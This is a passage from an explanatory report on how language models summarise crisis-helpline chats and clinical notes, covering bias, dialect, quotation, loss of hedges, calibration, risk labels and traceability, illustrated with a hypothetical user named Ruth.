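With Llama 3.1 8B and acted conversations between two people, average emotional similarity was 0.214 for ordinary summaries. Telling the model to preserve the emotional course raised it only to 0.225. Also labeling every utterance with an emotion raised it to 0.286, while a separate content score fell from 0.089 to 0.081. A developer who looked only at the content score would have missed the improvement. These figures are rough, because the model was small and also identified the emotions in the finished summaries, but they give a reason to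 test an instruction such as "keep the person's tone" before relying on it.

### The same care notes for a man and a woman

The most careful test of tone in care summaries is *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025), which examined whether a model would summarise the same needs differently for a man and for a woman. It used records of older people's needs from a London local authority, written by social workers between 2010 and 2020.

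The method is counterfactual, meaning that it changes one fact and keeps everything else the same. In simplified form, a model is fair if:

P(summary | woman, all other facts) = P(summary | man, all other facts)

Rickman first had Llama 3 correct the spelling and punctuation in each record, then had it produce a version with the gender swapped, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith" and "she" became "he". Rickman excluded records that wouldn't describe a comparable situation after the swap, such as those mentioning a mastectomy or domestic violence, and pairs whose sentences or word counts didn't match. That left 617 pairs, 361 of them originally about women.

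Four models then summarised both versions: Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, both from 2024, and BART and T5, both from 2019. A model can word the same record differently from one run to the next, so a single pair of summaries is weak evidence. Rickman ran every model at six length settings, which produced 29,616 summaries.

Two programs, Regard and SiEBERT, scored the summaries' sentiment from 0 to 1. Rickman rejected a third program because it gave different scores to the original records when only the gender had changed. In the table, a gap above zero means women's summaries were more positive than men's. The other columns count health terms in women's and men's summaries.

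| Model | Regard gap | SiEBERT gap | Physical health terms (women / men) | Mental health terms (women / men) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.0069 | 0.0420 | 14,391 / 15,065 | 3,351 / 3,623 |
| Llama 3 | −0.0021 | −0.0055 | 13,696 / 13,618 | 2,930 / 2,912 |
| BART | −0.0036 | 0.0094 | 6,735 / 6,734 | 1,608 / 1,704 |
| T5 | −0.0049 | −0.0100 | 5,568 / 5,640 | 1,426 / 1,379 |

All four of Gemma's differences were statistically significant, and none of Llama 3's were. Gemma used about 5% more physical health terms and 8% more mental health terms for men. These word counts are better evidence than the sentiment gaps, which are small, because the two programs' sentiment scores were barely correlated (0.09).

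In its summaries, Gemma used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women, and "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women. It used "despite" more often for women (753 times, against 478 for men), often in sentences about how well a woman managed. It also used "text" more often for women (5,042 times, against 2,726 for men) because it more often began a woman's summary by describing the document instead of the person.

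In one pair of summaries based on identical notes, the man was described as having a "complex medical history", no care package and poor mobility, while the woman was described as independent "despite her limitations". In another pair, the man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, but the woman's replaced these with "health complications". A check for unsupported claims could pass the woman's summary, since an infection is a health complication. Rickman also checked whether any of 54 medical terms appeared in a summary but not in its source, and found only 18 cases across all four models. The differences between Gemma's summaries therefore came mostly from omissions and vague wording, and very little from invented details.

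Cho (2026) describes Rickman's study in *Sex and gender in digital mental health* and writes that Gemma turned women's problems into "emotional sensitivity and anxiety", but Rickman's published Gemma examples don't show this. The closest result is for BART, which used "emotional" 33 times for women and six times for men.

The study doesn't show how today's models behave. It tested small versions of Gemma and Llama 3 on notes of no more than 500 words from one local authority. Llama 3 had also prepared the notes it later summarised, though Rickman checked that the pairs matched. No one tested whether social workers would have offered the women less care. Rickman thinks they might, because workers judge urgency partly from the record, though meeting the person should correct some of the error.

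The method applies to crisis chats better than the numbers do. A helpline could change Ruth to Robert in a chat, summarise both versions many times, and count how often each version's summaries include the earlier attempt or replace it with "past difficulties". It could vary age or ethnicity in the same way.

### Dialect and translation

Models may also rewrite the words of people who don't use standard English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open-weight models and found that they were more likely to continue a text in standard American English even when it began in African American English. The strongest trigger was negative concord, where two negatives express a single one, as in "ain't nobody". *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found a possible cause in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. These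 often gave higher scores to mainstream English, and their scores matched human preferences less well when the text was in African American Language.

Standardising someone's grammar takes away their voice but does little harm to a handoff if the meaning survives. Misreading the grammar could be dangerous. "I ain't got nobody" means the speaker is alone, but a reader who cancelled out the two negatives would record that the speaker has somebody, adding a protective factor that doesn't exist. Neither team tested summaries, so this error is hypothetical, but developers could test for it.

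Asking a model to paraphrase in the person's dialect could make the summary less faithful. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' imitations of African American speech were more positive in tone than the human originals and tended to reproduce stereotypes. Copying the person's exact words or paraphrasing them in plain standard English is safer.

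*Ambient scribe in general practice* (van Linschoten, van Loon and colleagues, 2026) studied 12 Dutch family doctors who tried an AI scribe. The doctors found that summaries tended to be worse when patients switched between languages, although the study doesn't measure by how much. Across all consultations, notes made with the scribe gave 15% more space to the patient's account but recorded 20% fewer symptoms. Some patients worried that the scribe would miss sarcasm.

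*Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* describes an AI scribe at Singapore General Hospital that uses GPT-4o to write notes from mixed-language transcripts without translating them first. This removes one step at which meaning could change. But if Ruth had written in Malay, any English quotation in her summary would still be the model's wording. The summary should label it as a translation and print the Malay beside it, in case the counsellor or a colleague can read it.

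### The case for quoting

Quoting avoids many of these problems because exact wording is evidence. A counsellor who reads Ruth's own words, "I'm not going to do anything, probably", can judge how sure she sounded, notice that she never mentioned suicide, and start the call with something she will recognise. The paraphrase "denies suicidal intent" gives the counsellor only the model's conclusion. Software can also check a quotation against the chat far more easily than a paraphrase.

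There is also a moral argument for quoting the person directly. *Epistemic Injustice and Illness* describes testimonial injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for a listener giving someone's word too little credit because of prejudice. People with mental illness are especially exposed to this, since others may treat the illness itself as a reason to doubt them. A quotation at least lets the responder read the person's own account.

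Quotation marks can signal disbelief. Beach, Saha and colleagues, in *Testimonial Injustice* (2021), read 600 notes from an American clinic and identified three ways doctors expressed doubt. Doctors put a patient's word in quotation marks, writing that she had a "reaction" to the medication. They used verbs such as "claims" and "insists". They also reported symptoms as hearsay, writing that a patient "says she has" a headache instead of that she has one.

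The team then used software to look for these features in 9,251 notes about 3,374 patients. The odds that a note contained a quotation were 48% higher for Black patients than for white patients, and 22% higher for women than for men. Notes about Black patients also contained more doubting verbs and more hearsay. Because a quotation may not express doubt, Beach, Harrigian and colleagues (2025) left quotations out of a later study of 13 million notes, *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility*. They counted only more explicit wording, such as "claims", "insists" and "poor historian". Fewer than 1% of notes contained any, but the odds were still 29% higher for Black patients than for white patients. They suggest that developers program AI note-writing tools to avoid such language.

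How much a writer quotes affects the tone. Public Health Post's *Written in Stigma* gives the example of a note that puts quotation marks around a patient's phrase "sinus doctor", which may convey the physician's disapproval. A summary stating that Ruth is "probably" safe would sound similarly sceptical, or even sarcastic. Quoting her whole sentence, with the question before it, is much less likely to sound that way.

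A crisis summary has to separate what Ruth wrote from what the model concluded, but "Ruth claims she once attempted suicide" invites doubt about the attempt. The usual clinical verbs aren't neutral either. *Race and Ethnicity and Clinician Linguistic Expressions of Doubt* examined 54,936 hospital admission notes and counted routine words such as "denies" and "complains" as language of doubt. Most notes contained such language, and notes about Black patients were more likely to contain it. A summary could avoid the problem by putting Ruth's statements under the heading "What Ruth wrote", without verbs such as "claims" or "says".

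### What stigmatising notes do to readers

Those studies measured what doctors wrote, not how it affected the next reader. Goddu, O’Conor and colleagues (2018) tested that effect in *Do Words Matter?* by randomly giving 413 medical students and residents one of two notes about the same invented patient, a 28-year-old man with sickle cell disease, a blood disorder that causes severe pain. One note used neutral language and the other stigmatising language.

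*Correction to: Do Words Matter?* (2019) reports that attitudes towards the patient, on a scale from 7 to 35, averaged 25.1 after the neutral note and 20.3 after the stigmatising one. Residents also chose how strongly to treat the pain, on a scale from 2 to 7, and averaged 5.3 after the neutral note and 4.7 after the stigmatising one. These figures differ slightly from those in the original abstract. More training didn't seem to protect readers, since HCPLive's *Stigmatizing Language in Medical Records Affects Future Treatment* reports that residents had more negative attitudes than students after either note.

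The experiment is strong evidence that wording can change a decision, because readers were randomly assigned to the notes. It doesn't isolate the effect of quotation marks, and the decision was about an invented patient. A study of mental health professionals comes closer to a crisis handoff. *Words Matter*, a training workshop on biased language, reports that professionals who read about a "substance abuser" were more likely to judge the person's character and recommend punishment than those who read about a "substance user".

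People in distress often describe themselves harshly, which makes quoting them difficult. If someone writes "I'm just a junkie", the line may be important evidence of shame, but it could also prejudice the responder. Replacing it with "reports substance use" would remove the evidence of shame along with the slur. A summary can quote the line once, attribute it to the person, and use neutral terms elsewhere. Training responders may also help. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Broken Records* (2018) reports that participants in the sickle cell experiment could recognise how the wording conveyed respect once the researchers prompted them.

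### Selective quotes, lost context and privacy

An accurate quotation can still mislead. Ruth's line becomes a firm assurance if the summary cuts it off after "anything". A model can also make her seem closer to acting than she may be by quoting only her most alarming remarks, or make her seem safe by quoting only what she said about the sister's visit. Readers may trust the selection more because the words are real. An evaluator should check which lines a summary quotes as well as whether it copied them correctly.

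Quotes also lose their context. Without the chatbot's question about safety, "I'm not going to do anything, probably" could be about her headaches or the row at work. Other lines might be jokes, song lyrics or somebody else's words. For each quote about the person's safety, the summary should include the message it answered and roughly where the quote appeared in the chat.

Privacy also limits quotation, and alerts like OpenAI's quote nothing. Exact words can identify people, including those outside the chat, such as the colleague Ruth argued with. They may also stay in a record long after the night she wrote them. Yang and Ha's proposed safety gate treats raw transcript in a summary as a privacy fault, so a service that wants quotations would have to allow short, relevant ones.

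## Uncertainty: doubt, ambiguity and questions never asked

A short quotation can preserve Ruth's "probably", but quoting her can't show which questions nobody asked. A chat like hers contains four kinds of uncertainty, and a responder would handle each differently.

The person may be ambivalent. Someone in crisis can want to die and want to live within the same hour, and Ruth's "probably" may express that. A counsellor can talk it through with her but can't resolve it by checking a fact, because Ruth may not know what she will do.

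The wording may allow more than one reading. In Ruth's reply, "anything" could mean suicide, less serious self-harm, or any drastic step that night. Putting her papers in order could mean writing a will or sorting bills after the move. Ruth knows what she meant, so one question could settle each ambiguity.

The chatbot may never have asked whether the person had a suicide plan or access to means. Human crisis workers leave similar gaps. Broadbent, Medina Grespan and colleagues (2023), in *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk*, cite a study in which over half of telephone crisis calls included no assessment of suicide risk.

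Finally, the summariser's own interpretation may be uncertain. A model that connects the dog with the papers is making an inference that may be weak. A counsellor can judge that inference from the relevant lines of the chat, without contacting Ruth.

The sentence "User denies suicidal intent" removes all four. "Denies" turns a wavering answer into a firm no, and "suicidal intent" is only one possible meaning of "anything". A counsellor may infer that somebody asked about suicide, and assume that they also asked about plans and means. The sentence also looks like a plain report of what Ruth wrote, so it gives no sign that a model had to interpret her. A counsellor with a long queue could reasonably move on to the next case.

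### Stated, denied, unclear, not asked

A summary can keep these differences by giving each risk signal one of four labels:

- **Stated:** the person said it.
- **Denied:** the person clearly said that it wasn't so.
- **Unclear:** the person said something relevant, but with doubt or in words that allow more than one reading.
- **Not asked:** nobody asked, and the person didn't bring it up.

With a separate line for the model's interpretation, Ruth's summary would look like this:

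| Label | Ruth's summary |
|---|---|
| Stated | One past attempt. Gave the dog away. Put her papers in order. Sister arrives Saturday |
| Denied | Nothing |
| Unclear | Asked if safe: "I'm not going to do anything, probably" |
| Not asked | Suicidal thoughts, plan, access to means |
| Model's reading | Possible preparation for suicide. Recent move may explain the dog |

Ruth didn't deny having a plan, because the chatbot never asked her. If it had asked and she had written "no", then "plan: denied" would be accurate, and a counsellor would want to know it. "Denied" is useful only if the model reserves it for such answers.

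The labels don't match the four kinds of uncertainty one to one. Ambivalence and ambiguity are both labelled "unclear", so the summary has to quote the words and let the counsellor work out which it is. A question that Ruth ignored would also be labelled "unclear", with a note that she didn't answer.

"Not asked" is the hardest label for a model to produce unprompted. The developer has to give the model a fixed list of topics to check against, as with the omissions that Fox and colleagues looked for.

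### How often models keep a hedge

A hedge is a word or phrase that marks doubt, such as "probably". The closest test of what happens to hedges in a handoff comes from hospital records. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) collected 1,200 clinical documents and used fixed rules to extract 9,184 findings and the words showing how certain the writer was, as in "possible pneumonia". They sorted the findings into five levels: certainly absent, probable, possible, indeterminate, and under investigation.

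Three models then wrote handoff summaries for clinicians, using either a plain instruction or one that also told them to rely only on the source and keep uncertain statements uncertain.

| Model and instruction | Findings kept | Kept findings with the same level of certainty | Kept findings turned into flat assertions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, plain | 55% | 43% | 42% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, told to keep doubt | 68% | 63% | 25% |
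| Gemini 2.5 Flash, plain | 50% | 46% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, told to keep doubt | 62% | 63% | 24% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, plain | 53% | 44% | 38% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, told to keep doubt | 59% | 56% | 29% |

Multiplying the first two columns gives the share of all findings that reached the reader with their certainty unchanged. This share was about 23% with the plain instruction and at most 42% with the fuller one. Leaving out some of the findings was probably reasonable, but changing "possible pneumonia" to "pneumonia" is an error. The models made the opposite error, adding doubt, in only about 2% of the findings they kept.

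The models did worse when they rewrote the documents in plain language for patients. With the plain instruction, they preserved the level of certainty for only 34% to 39% of the findings they kept. Any service that plans to send a friendly, readable summary to someone like Ruth's sister could have the same problem.

When Du and colleagues showed Gemini one finding at a time and asked how certain the writer was, it chose the right level 78% of the time. So it could often identify a hedge that it might drop while summarising. A developer could therefore have a model check each hedge in the chat against the finished summary. BERTScore could not replace this check, because it was around 82% under every condition.

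These models are smaller or older than the best ones now available. Two reviewers checked a sample of the extracted findings and judged 82% correct. The scheme also classes "denies" as "certainly absent", so if a second summary repeated the false denial in Ruth's summary, this test would count the certainty as faithfully preserved.

Ruth's "probably" is closer to ordinary speech than doctors' hedges, which are fairly standard. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026) studied summaries of 74 long Japanese medical videos by Qwen2, a small, older model. Conversational hedges such as "maybe" and "I feel that" became much rarer in the summaries, while formal ones such as "it is considered that" became slightly more common. Words of certainty and words about emotions and other people also became less common.

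A second model then judged whether each video was medically sound. It passed one of the 64 misleading videos when given the full transcripts and 32 when given the summaries. Missing hedges can't explain all of that difference, and a counsellor might be a better judge than this model. But the result does show that the same material can seem far more trustworthy after it is summarised.

A user's distress may make models less likely to express uncertainty. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites research by Jackson and colleagues in which models were less likely to explain probabilities when a scenario was severe or the user sounded anxious. Those were replies to users, so researchers still need to test whether summaries of anxious chats lose more hedges than summaries of calm ones.

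### Overgeneralised research papers

A summary can also overstate its source while keeping words like "may". Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, examined whether models state scientific conclusions more broadly than the original papers do. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with their sources, 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles from leading journals.

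Peters and Chin-Yee looked for three changes: a result about a particular group becoming a claim about a whole category, a past-tense result moving into the present tense, and a description becoming a recommendation. In one case, a 26-week trial found that certain doses of a diabetes drug controlled blood sugar better than a placebo in young people. LLaMA 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them.

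Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion of this kind, compared with 89 of LLaMA 3.3's summaries, 65 of ChatGPT-4o's and 46 of DeepSeek's. The Claude models' counts ranged from 19 to 40 and did not differ significantly from the abstracts'. For the full articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by experts for other doctors.

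Most models did worse when the prompt told them not to introduce any inaccuracies. DeepSeek's count rose from 46 to 87 and ChatGPT-4o's from 65 to 80, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. Du and colleagues' fuller instruction had the opposite effect, perhaps because it specified what to preserve. The two studies used different models and texts, so this is only a guess, but "keep every 'probably' and 'I don't know'" seems a safer instruction for a helpline than "be accurate".

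A helpline can infer almost nothing about its own summaries from these percentages. The models date from March 2025 or earlier. The main error was generalizing a paper's results beyond the people it sampled, whereas Ruth's chat is about one person. Papers also state their limits in careful, conventional language, while a distressed person may express doubt through a joke, an unfinished sentence or a change of subject.

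The kinds of error carry over better. "On Tuesday night, Ruth wrote that she probably wouldn't do anything" could become "Ruth is not suicidal", and a colleague reading that on Thursday might think it describes how she is now. "Her sister arrives on Saturday" could become "No action needed before the weekend". The stretched category also has a rough equivalent, if several missed meals become "Ruth doesn't eat". An evaluator who only counted hedges could miss all three errors.

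### Can a model report its own doubt?

A developer could have the model attach a confidence figure to each interpretation, such as "preparing for suicide, 70%". The figure helps a counsellor only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its 70% claims turn out to be right about 70% of the time:

P(claim is correct | stated confidence = p) = p

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) compared confidence with accuracy in 11 models on six sets of questions. The models' average confidence was 88%, but 79% of their answers were correct. They were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. In one task, they estimated how long a person would live and the chance that this estimate was close. On the hardest version, they estimated a 34% chance of being within a year, when the true chance was under 10%.

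Models designed to reason before answering were much better calibrated. Across the whole lifespan task, their average confidence was 53.5% and their true success rate was 54.2%, while the ordinary chat models averaged 66.5% confidence and 52.8% success. This result is encouraging, but researchers can check lifespan guesses against official life tables, and they have no equivalent reference for what people mean when they mention giving away a dog. Overconfidence is most likely in hard cases, including indirect remarks like this one.

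*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on missing information, is more relevant to the "not asked" label. It removed the correct answer from 500 multiple-choice medical questions and offered "insufficient information" in its place. Some of the five models kept choosing a wrong answer with high confidence. A separate test kept the correct answer but warned that details might be missing, and only GPT-5's confidence was comparatively well calibrated. A summariser with the same weakness might write "no plan" when nobody had asked about one.

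A model's verbal hedges may be no more reliable than its numerical confidence scores. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) compared the hedges of 13 models with how consistently each model gave the same answer to a repeated question. Within one task, a phrase such as "I think" corresponded to a fairly steady level of consistency, but that level changed from task to task. The models' ranking of hedges from weak to strong was also less stable across tasks than it first appeared. For Qwen3-32B, the correlation between rankings on different tasks fell from 0.88 to 0.27 once the researchers excluded sentences with no hedge. A counsellor who learns what a model means by "likely" in one kind of case therefore can't assume it means the same in another.

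*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models contain a well-calibrated internal signal of whether they are right, but that this signal is almost unrelated to the confidence they express. Adjusting the stated confidence to match the signal improved calibration four- to sevenfold. The method requires access to the model's internals, which a helpline that rents a commercial model usually lacks. Until the method is widely available, a note such as "Recent move may explain the dog" is more useful to a counsellor than a confidence score of "70%", because it gives a specific alternative to ask about.

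### The case for a single risk label

Many services reduce all this to a single label of low, medium or high. A label is attractive when one counsellor has 20 chats waiting, because it takes a second to read and software can sort by it. Staff on the next shift can also see which cases worried their colleagues on the last one.

Broadbent and colleagues studied 5,992 conversations from SafeUT, a text-based crisis service in the American West. Counsellors had rated 85.3% of them as low risk, 9.3% as moderate and 3.5% as high, and had made an emergency referral in the remaining 2%. With these labels, a supervisor short of time could first read the high-risk and emergency conversations, which make up about 5.5% of the total.

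Labels can also give different professions a common language. Saltz and Leibowicz credit the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale with doing this for clinicians. The scale uses set questions about the wish to be dead, suicidal thoughts, method, intent, plan and past behaviour. If a nurse and a counsellor both use it, "thoughts with a plan" means the same to both and is more informative than "medium".

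That advantage depends on someone asking the questions. Nobody asked Ruth, so a model that gave her a score would have to invent most of the answers. An accurate result would be "scale not completed", followed by the one item she volunteered, her past attempt.

### The case against

The usual measure of how well a tool forecasts suicide is its positive predictive value, the share of its warnings that are correct. The *Letter to Education Providers and Members of Psychological Professions Workforce Stakeholder Group* (2023), sent to UK organisations, puts this value below 5% for suicide risk tools, mainly because suicide is rare, even among people in distress. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 people will die by suicide, and a tool flags 8 of them along with a fifth of the other 990. The tool catches most of the people in danger, but it flags 206 people in all, so only about 4% of its warnings are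 correct.

A single label also hides how a conversation changed. SafeUT told its counsellors to rate each conversation as a whole, and Broadbent and colleagues trained a model, now dated, to reproduce the ratings. It missed 38% of the higher-risk conversations. Four reviewers then reread 32 conversations that the model had rated lower than the counsellor had, and agreed with the model on 15. In 20 of the 32, the person's original problem had been largely resolved by the end. Some of the disagreement may therefore have been about whether the label should reflect the worst point in the conversation or how it ended. All 32 were disputed cases, so they don't show how often counsellors' labels are wrong in general.

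In its 2022 guideline on self-harm, England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) tells staff not to sort people into low, medium or high risk to predict suicide or further self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment or goes home. The committee also considered using these labels for communication between clinicians, as a handoff would, but concluded that the harms, including the false impression that risk stays the same, outweigh any benefit. According to the University of Manchester's *Clinical guidelines on risk assessment*, newer guidance from NHS England similarly moves from risk categories to a more personal assessment of safety.

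Critics argue that well-validated prediction models could still improve care, and that future versions of the guideline should take account of better evidence as it appears.

### Someone still has to go first

Twenty people may be waiting for one counsellor, who has to choose whom to help first even if the summaries carry no risk labels. If the summaries offer no guidance, the counsellor will probably take people in order of arrival, which is a poor way to decide who can safely wait.

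A tool that predicts badly can still help decide whom to call first. In the example with 1,000 people, 8 of the 206 flagged people die, compared with 2 of the 794 others. The flagged group's death rate is about 15 times as high, so it makes sense to call them first. Refusing help to everyone else would make no sense, because two of the ten deaths are among them. The numbers are invented, and real tools may separate people by risk less well. NICE objects most strongly to forecasting and to rationing care, and a queue in which everyone gets a call involves neither.

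NICE tells family doctors to prioritise a referral when distress is rising, high or sustained, when self-harm or suicidal intent is increasing, when the person asks for more support, or when the doctor is concerned. For ambulance crews, it lists information to record and pass on, including the home environment, the person's support network, the history leading to the self-harm, their emotional state and any medicines in the home, but no risk label. This guidance is for care after self-harm, but most of it covers how someone is now, which a chat summary can report.

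For Ruth, the top line could be "Call tonight: possible preparation, safety unclear, nobody asked about plan or means." This gives reasons that the counsellor can dispute, and "call tonight" applies only until morning, while "high risk" can stay in a record for years. "Tonight", "tomorrow" and "this week" would still sort the queue in much the same way as high, medium and low.

The service has to decide how unanswered questions affect a person's place in the queue. A program that adds up stated signals adds nothing to Ruth's score for a plan or access to means, just as if she had denied both. Someone who calmly answered "no" to every question could then be ranked next to someone who was never asked. A safer rule would move a person up the queue when there are worrying signs and the main questions are unanswered.

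### Caveats under time pressure

If a summary hedges every line, even the one saying Ruth had a headache, the counsellor can't tell which doubts matter and may ignore them all. A developer who fears blame for a missed danger could also train a model to mark everything "unclear", which would protect the company without helping the counsellor or the person in distress.

Doctors, who are also short of time, seem to want some hedges. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, compared 62,811 sections of AI-drafted notes with the versions clinicians signed. In the passages they reworded, clinicians removed 6,990 hedging terms and added 10,381. The most common swap was from "likely" to "possibly".

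This evidence is weaker than it looks. The reworded passages also grew by about 43%, so hedges became only slightly denser, and the list of hedging terms included common words such as "or" and "if". About 90% of the sections had no hedging-related change of this kind. Clinicians in an earlier study also described hedging as a form of legal protection, which benefits the writer. None of this shows that the next reader made better decisions.

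The labels partly meet the objection because they take up little room. Ruth's labelled summary has 49 words, including the labels, while the abstractive version with the false denial has 19. The extra 30 words cover the dog, the papers and her actual reply. A hurried counsellor can also use "Not asked" immediately as a list of questions for the call.

The objection still holds for doubts that wouldn't change what a counsellor does, such as whether Ruth's headaches began on Sunday or Monday. The summary can leave those out. The word "probably" has to stay, because without it a counsellor might not call until morning. A helpline could test which doubts to include by giving some counsellors a labelled summary of a chat and others an unlabelled one, with a minute to read it, and comparing whom they would call first and what they would ask.

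## Whether responders can check a summary, and whether they do

A counsellor who reads "Possible preparation for suicide" in Ruth's summary may want to know which of her remarks led to that line. A summary has traceability if a reader can follow each claim back to the passage it rests on. "Gave away the dog" would link to the message in which Ruth mentioned it, and "possible preparation" would link to that message and the one about her papers. As a score:

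traceability = claims linked to a passage that supports them / all claims in the summary

The linked passage has to support the claim, because a model can attach a real quotation to a false statement. If "denies suicidal intent" links to "I'm not going to do anything, probably", a counsellor who opens the link can spot the mistake. A program that only counts links will miss it, and so will a counsellor who sees the link and assumes the claim is right.

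### Tying a summary to its source

A developer can have the model collect evidence before it writes the summary. Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025) did this in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* for patients admitted to a Boston hospital with heart failure. The team listed what a doctor needs to know about these patients. A model pulled those details from old notes, then wrote a summary that listed its references to the notes at the bottom. Physicians valued the references but disliked scrolling down to them, and suggested showing the source when the cursor hovers over a claim. In a chat summary, each claim could link to the person's message and the question before it.

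Extraction can also prevent misreadings. Jeon, Yoo and colleagues (2024), in *A Dual-Prompting for Interpretable Mental Health Language Models*, summarised Reddit posts, including one by a person who recalled a suicide attempt and wrote of "wishing to do it now". Without extracted phrases, the model's summary reported "self-distrust in achievements", as if the person were wishing for success. The team found that such inventions were frequent without extraction, but they judged this by reading examples because they had no expert answers to compare with. They gave the model the full posts as well as the phrases. A summary written from the phrases alone can't include any remark that the extraction missed.

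Another method is to write several drafts and keep the best. Jeon and colleagues had a model score each draft from 1 to 10 on how well it agreed with the posts, then kept the highest scorer. This method can't restore a detail that every draft omits. If five independent drafts each had an even chance of omitting Ruth's dog, all five would omit it only about 3% of the time, but drafts by one model may well share their omissions. A consistency score also isn't higher for a draft because it includes the dog.

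Software can check a quotation by searching the chat for the exact string, but models often correct people's typing, so a genuine quotation can fail this search. Blanco-Cuaresma (2024), in *Psychological Assessments with Large Language Models*, avoided this problem with formal rules that let the model write highlights using only words from the person's post, in their original order. Such rules might still let a model skip a "not", which requiring an unbroken match would prevent. Even an unbroken match would accept "I'm not going to do anything" with the "probably" before or after it cut off, so it is safer for the software to show the whole message around every quotation.

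None of these methods will lead a counsellor to an omission, because a link has to start from a claim in the summary. To find omissions, the counsellor needs a list of passages that the summary may have left out, which OmitEHR, the tool by Lin and colleagues, produces. Two clinicians reviewed its 250 candidates, and 141 were confirmed by at least one of them, compared with 83 of 250 from a pipeline built on GPT-5-mini. The tools did about equally well when the clinicians looked only at the top candidate, so OmitEHR's advantage depends on somebody reading further down the list. A counsellor with a queue would also have to read the other 109 candidates, which neither clinician confirmed.

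### The CLPsych 2024 competition

*Overview of the CLPsych 2024 Shared Task* (Chim, Tsakalidis and colleagues, 2024) describes an early large test of finding evidence for suicide risk levels in text, a competition at the 2024 workshop on Computational Linguistics and Clinical Psychology (CLPsych). The organisers gave each team 162 posts by 125 users of a Reddit forum about suicide, along with each user's risk level. Experts had already rated 13 of the users as low risk, 74 as moderate and 38 as severe. Each team's system had to highlight the phrases that supported the rating and summarise the evidence in up to 300 tokens.

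Two graduate students in clinical psychology, whom a senior expert trained, produced the reference highlights and summaries. The main score for highlights was:

recall = average, over the reference highlights, of the highest BERTScore recall with any of the system's highlights

A second version of the score penalised systems that highlighted more text than the students had. For summaries, an entailment model estimated the probability that a sentence of the system's summary contradicted a sentence of the reference:

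consistency = average, over all pairs of sentences, of (1 − probability of contradiction)

Fifteen teams submitted results. Recall ranged from 0.577 to 0.944, with all but one team at 0.85 or above, and the best consistency was 0.979. Three of the teams illustrate what the scores reward:

| Team | Recall | Recall adjusted for length | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| SophiaADS | 0.944 | 0.489 | 0.944 |
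| UZH_CLyp | 0.910 | 0.742 | 0.979 |
| MHNLP | 0.910 | 0.197 | 0.873 |

UZH_CLyp and MHNLP had the same recall, but MHNLP reached it by highlighting far more text. A counsellor who had to read all of it would save little time. The consistency score, like faithfulness, does not measure omissions, and a bland sentence such as "The user is going through a difficult period" can score well because it contradicts almost nothing.

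These results are now out of date. To protect users' privacy, the organisers banned commercial cloud models, and about half of the submissions used models with seven billion parameters or fewer. Those users had also chosen to post in a forum about suicide, whereas Ruth begins by talking about her headaches.

### Looking for support for a label

The competition gave systems the risk level before they searched for evidence, which would be a serious flaw in a handoff. Blanco-Cuaresma even wrote the first sentence of each summary for the model, stating the level. The organisers reasonably wanted to find out why experts had rated these users as they did, but a service that receives Ruth's chat has no expert rating to explain.

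If a classifier has marked Ruth as low risk, a model could support that label with her line about not doing anything and her sister's visit. If the label were high risk, the model could instead quote what she said about the dog, the papers and the earlier attempt. The counsellor would probably trust the label more because of this evidence, even though the model chose the evidence to fit the label.

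The competition couldn't expose this problem because the organisers left out the 36 users whom the experts had rated as having no risk, so no system was tested on a case with nothing to find. A system that must return something may return irrelevant text. One error that Jeon and colleagues report is a highlight, supposedly evidence of suicide risk, in which a user calls the forum "a fantastic place".

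Results were also weaker for lower-risk users on every measure except recall. For the best of Blanco-Cuaresma's official entries, the worst contradictions averaged 0.178 for low-risk users and 0.045 for high-risk users. Chim and colleagues suggest that the signs of lower risk are subtler and protective factors harder to describe. Only 13 users were at low risk, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

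A developer can test whether a priority label affects what a model quotes by giving it the same chat labelled "low", "moderate" and "high" and comparing the quotations. It is safer to have the model gather evidence on both sides without a label, and to let a person or another program set the priority afterwards.

Later work has only partly moved away from labels. The workshop's 2025 competition turned to how people's mental states change over a series of posts, and *A Baseline for Self-state Identification and Classification in Mental Health Data* (2025) was one entry. In *Beyond Risk Prediction*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) built a system for a newer challenge with 1,635 labelled posts. The system predicts one of four risk levels itself, rather than being given one, and then looks for evidence. If it predicts the lowest level, a fixed rule sets the evidence to "none".

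In testing, the system wrongly gave 37 posts the lowest level, so the rule would have suppressed any evidence in them, a danger Hu and colleagues acknowledge. They had also removed 23 lowest-level posts from the evidence data because annotators had marked evidence in them, which suggests that the rule can fail even when the label is right. The search for evidence starts from suicide-related words, so it would probably miss the dog and the papers as well.

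Another part of the same system comes closer to what responders need from a handoff. It checks each post against definitions of 19 risk factors and five protective factors, without using the predicted level. It is also the least accurate part, with an F1 score of 0.56.

### What counsellors do with machine text

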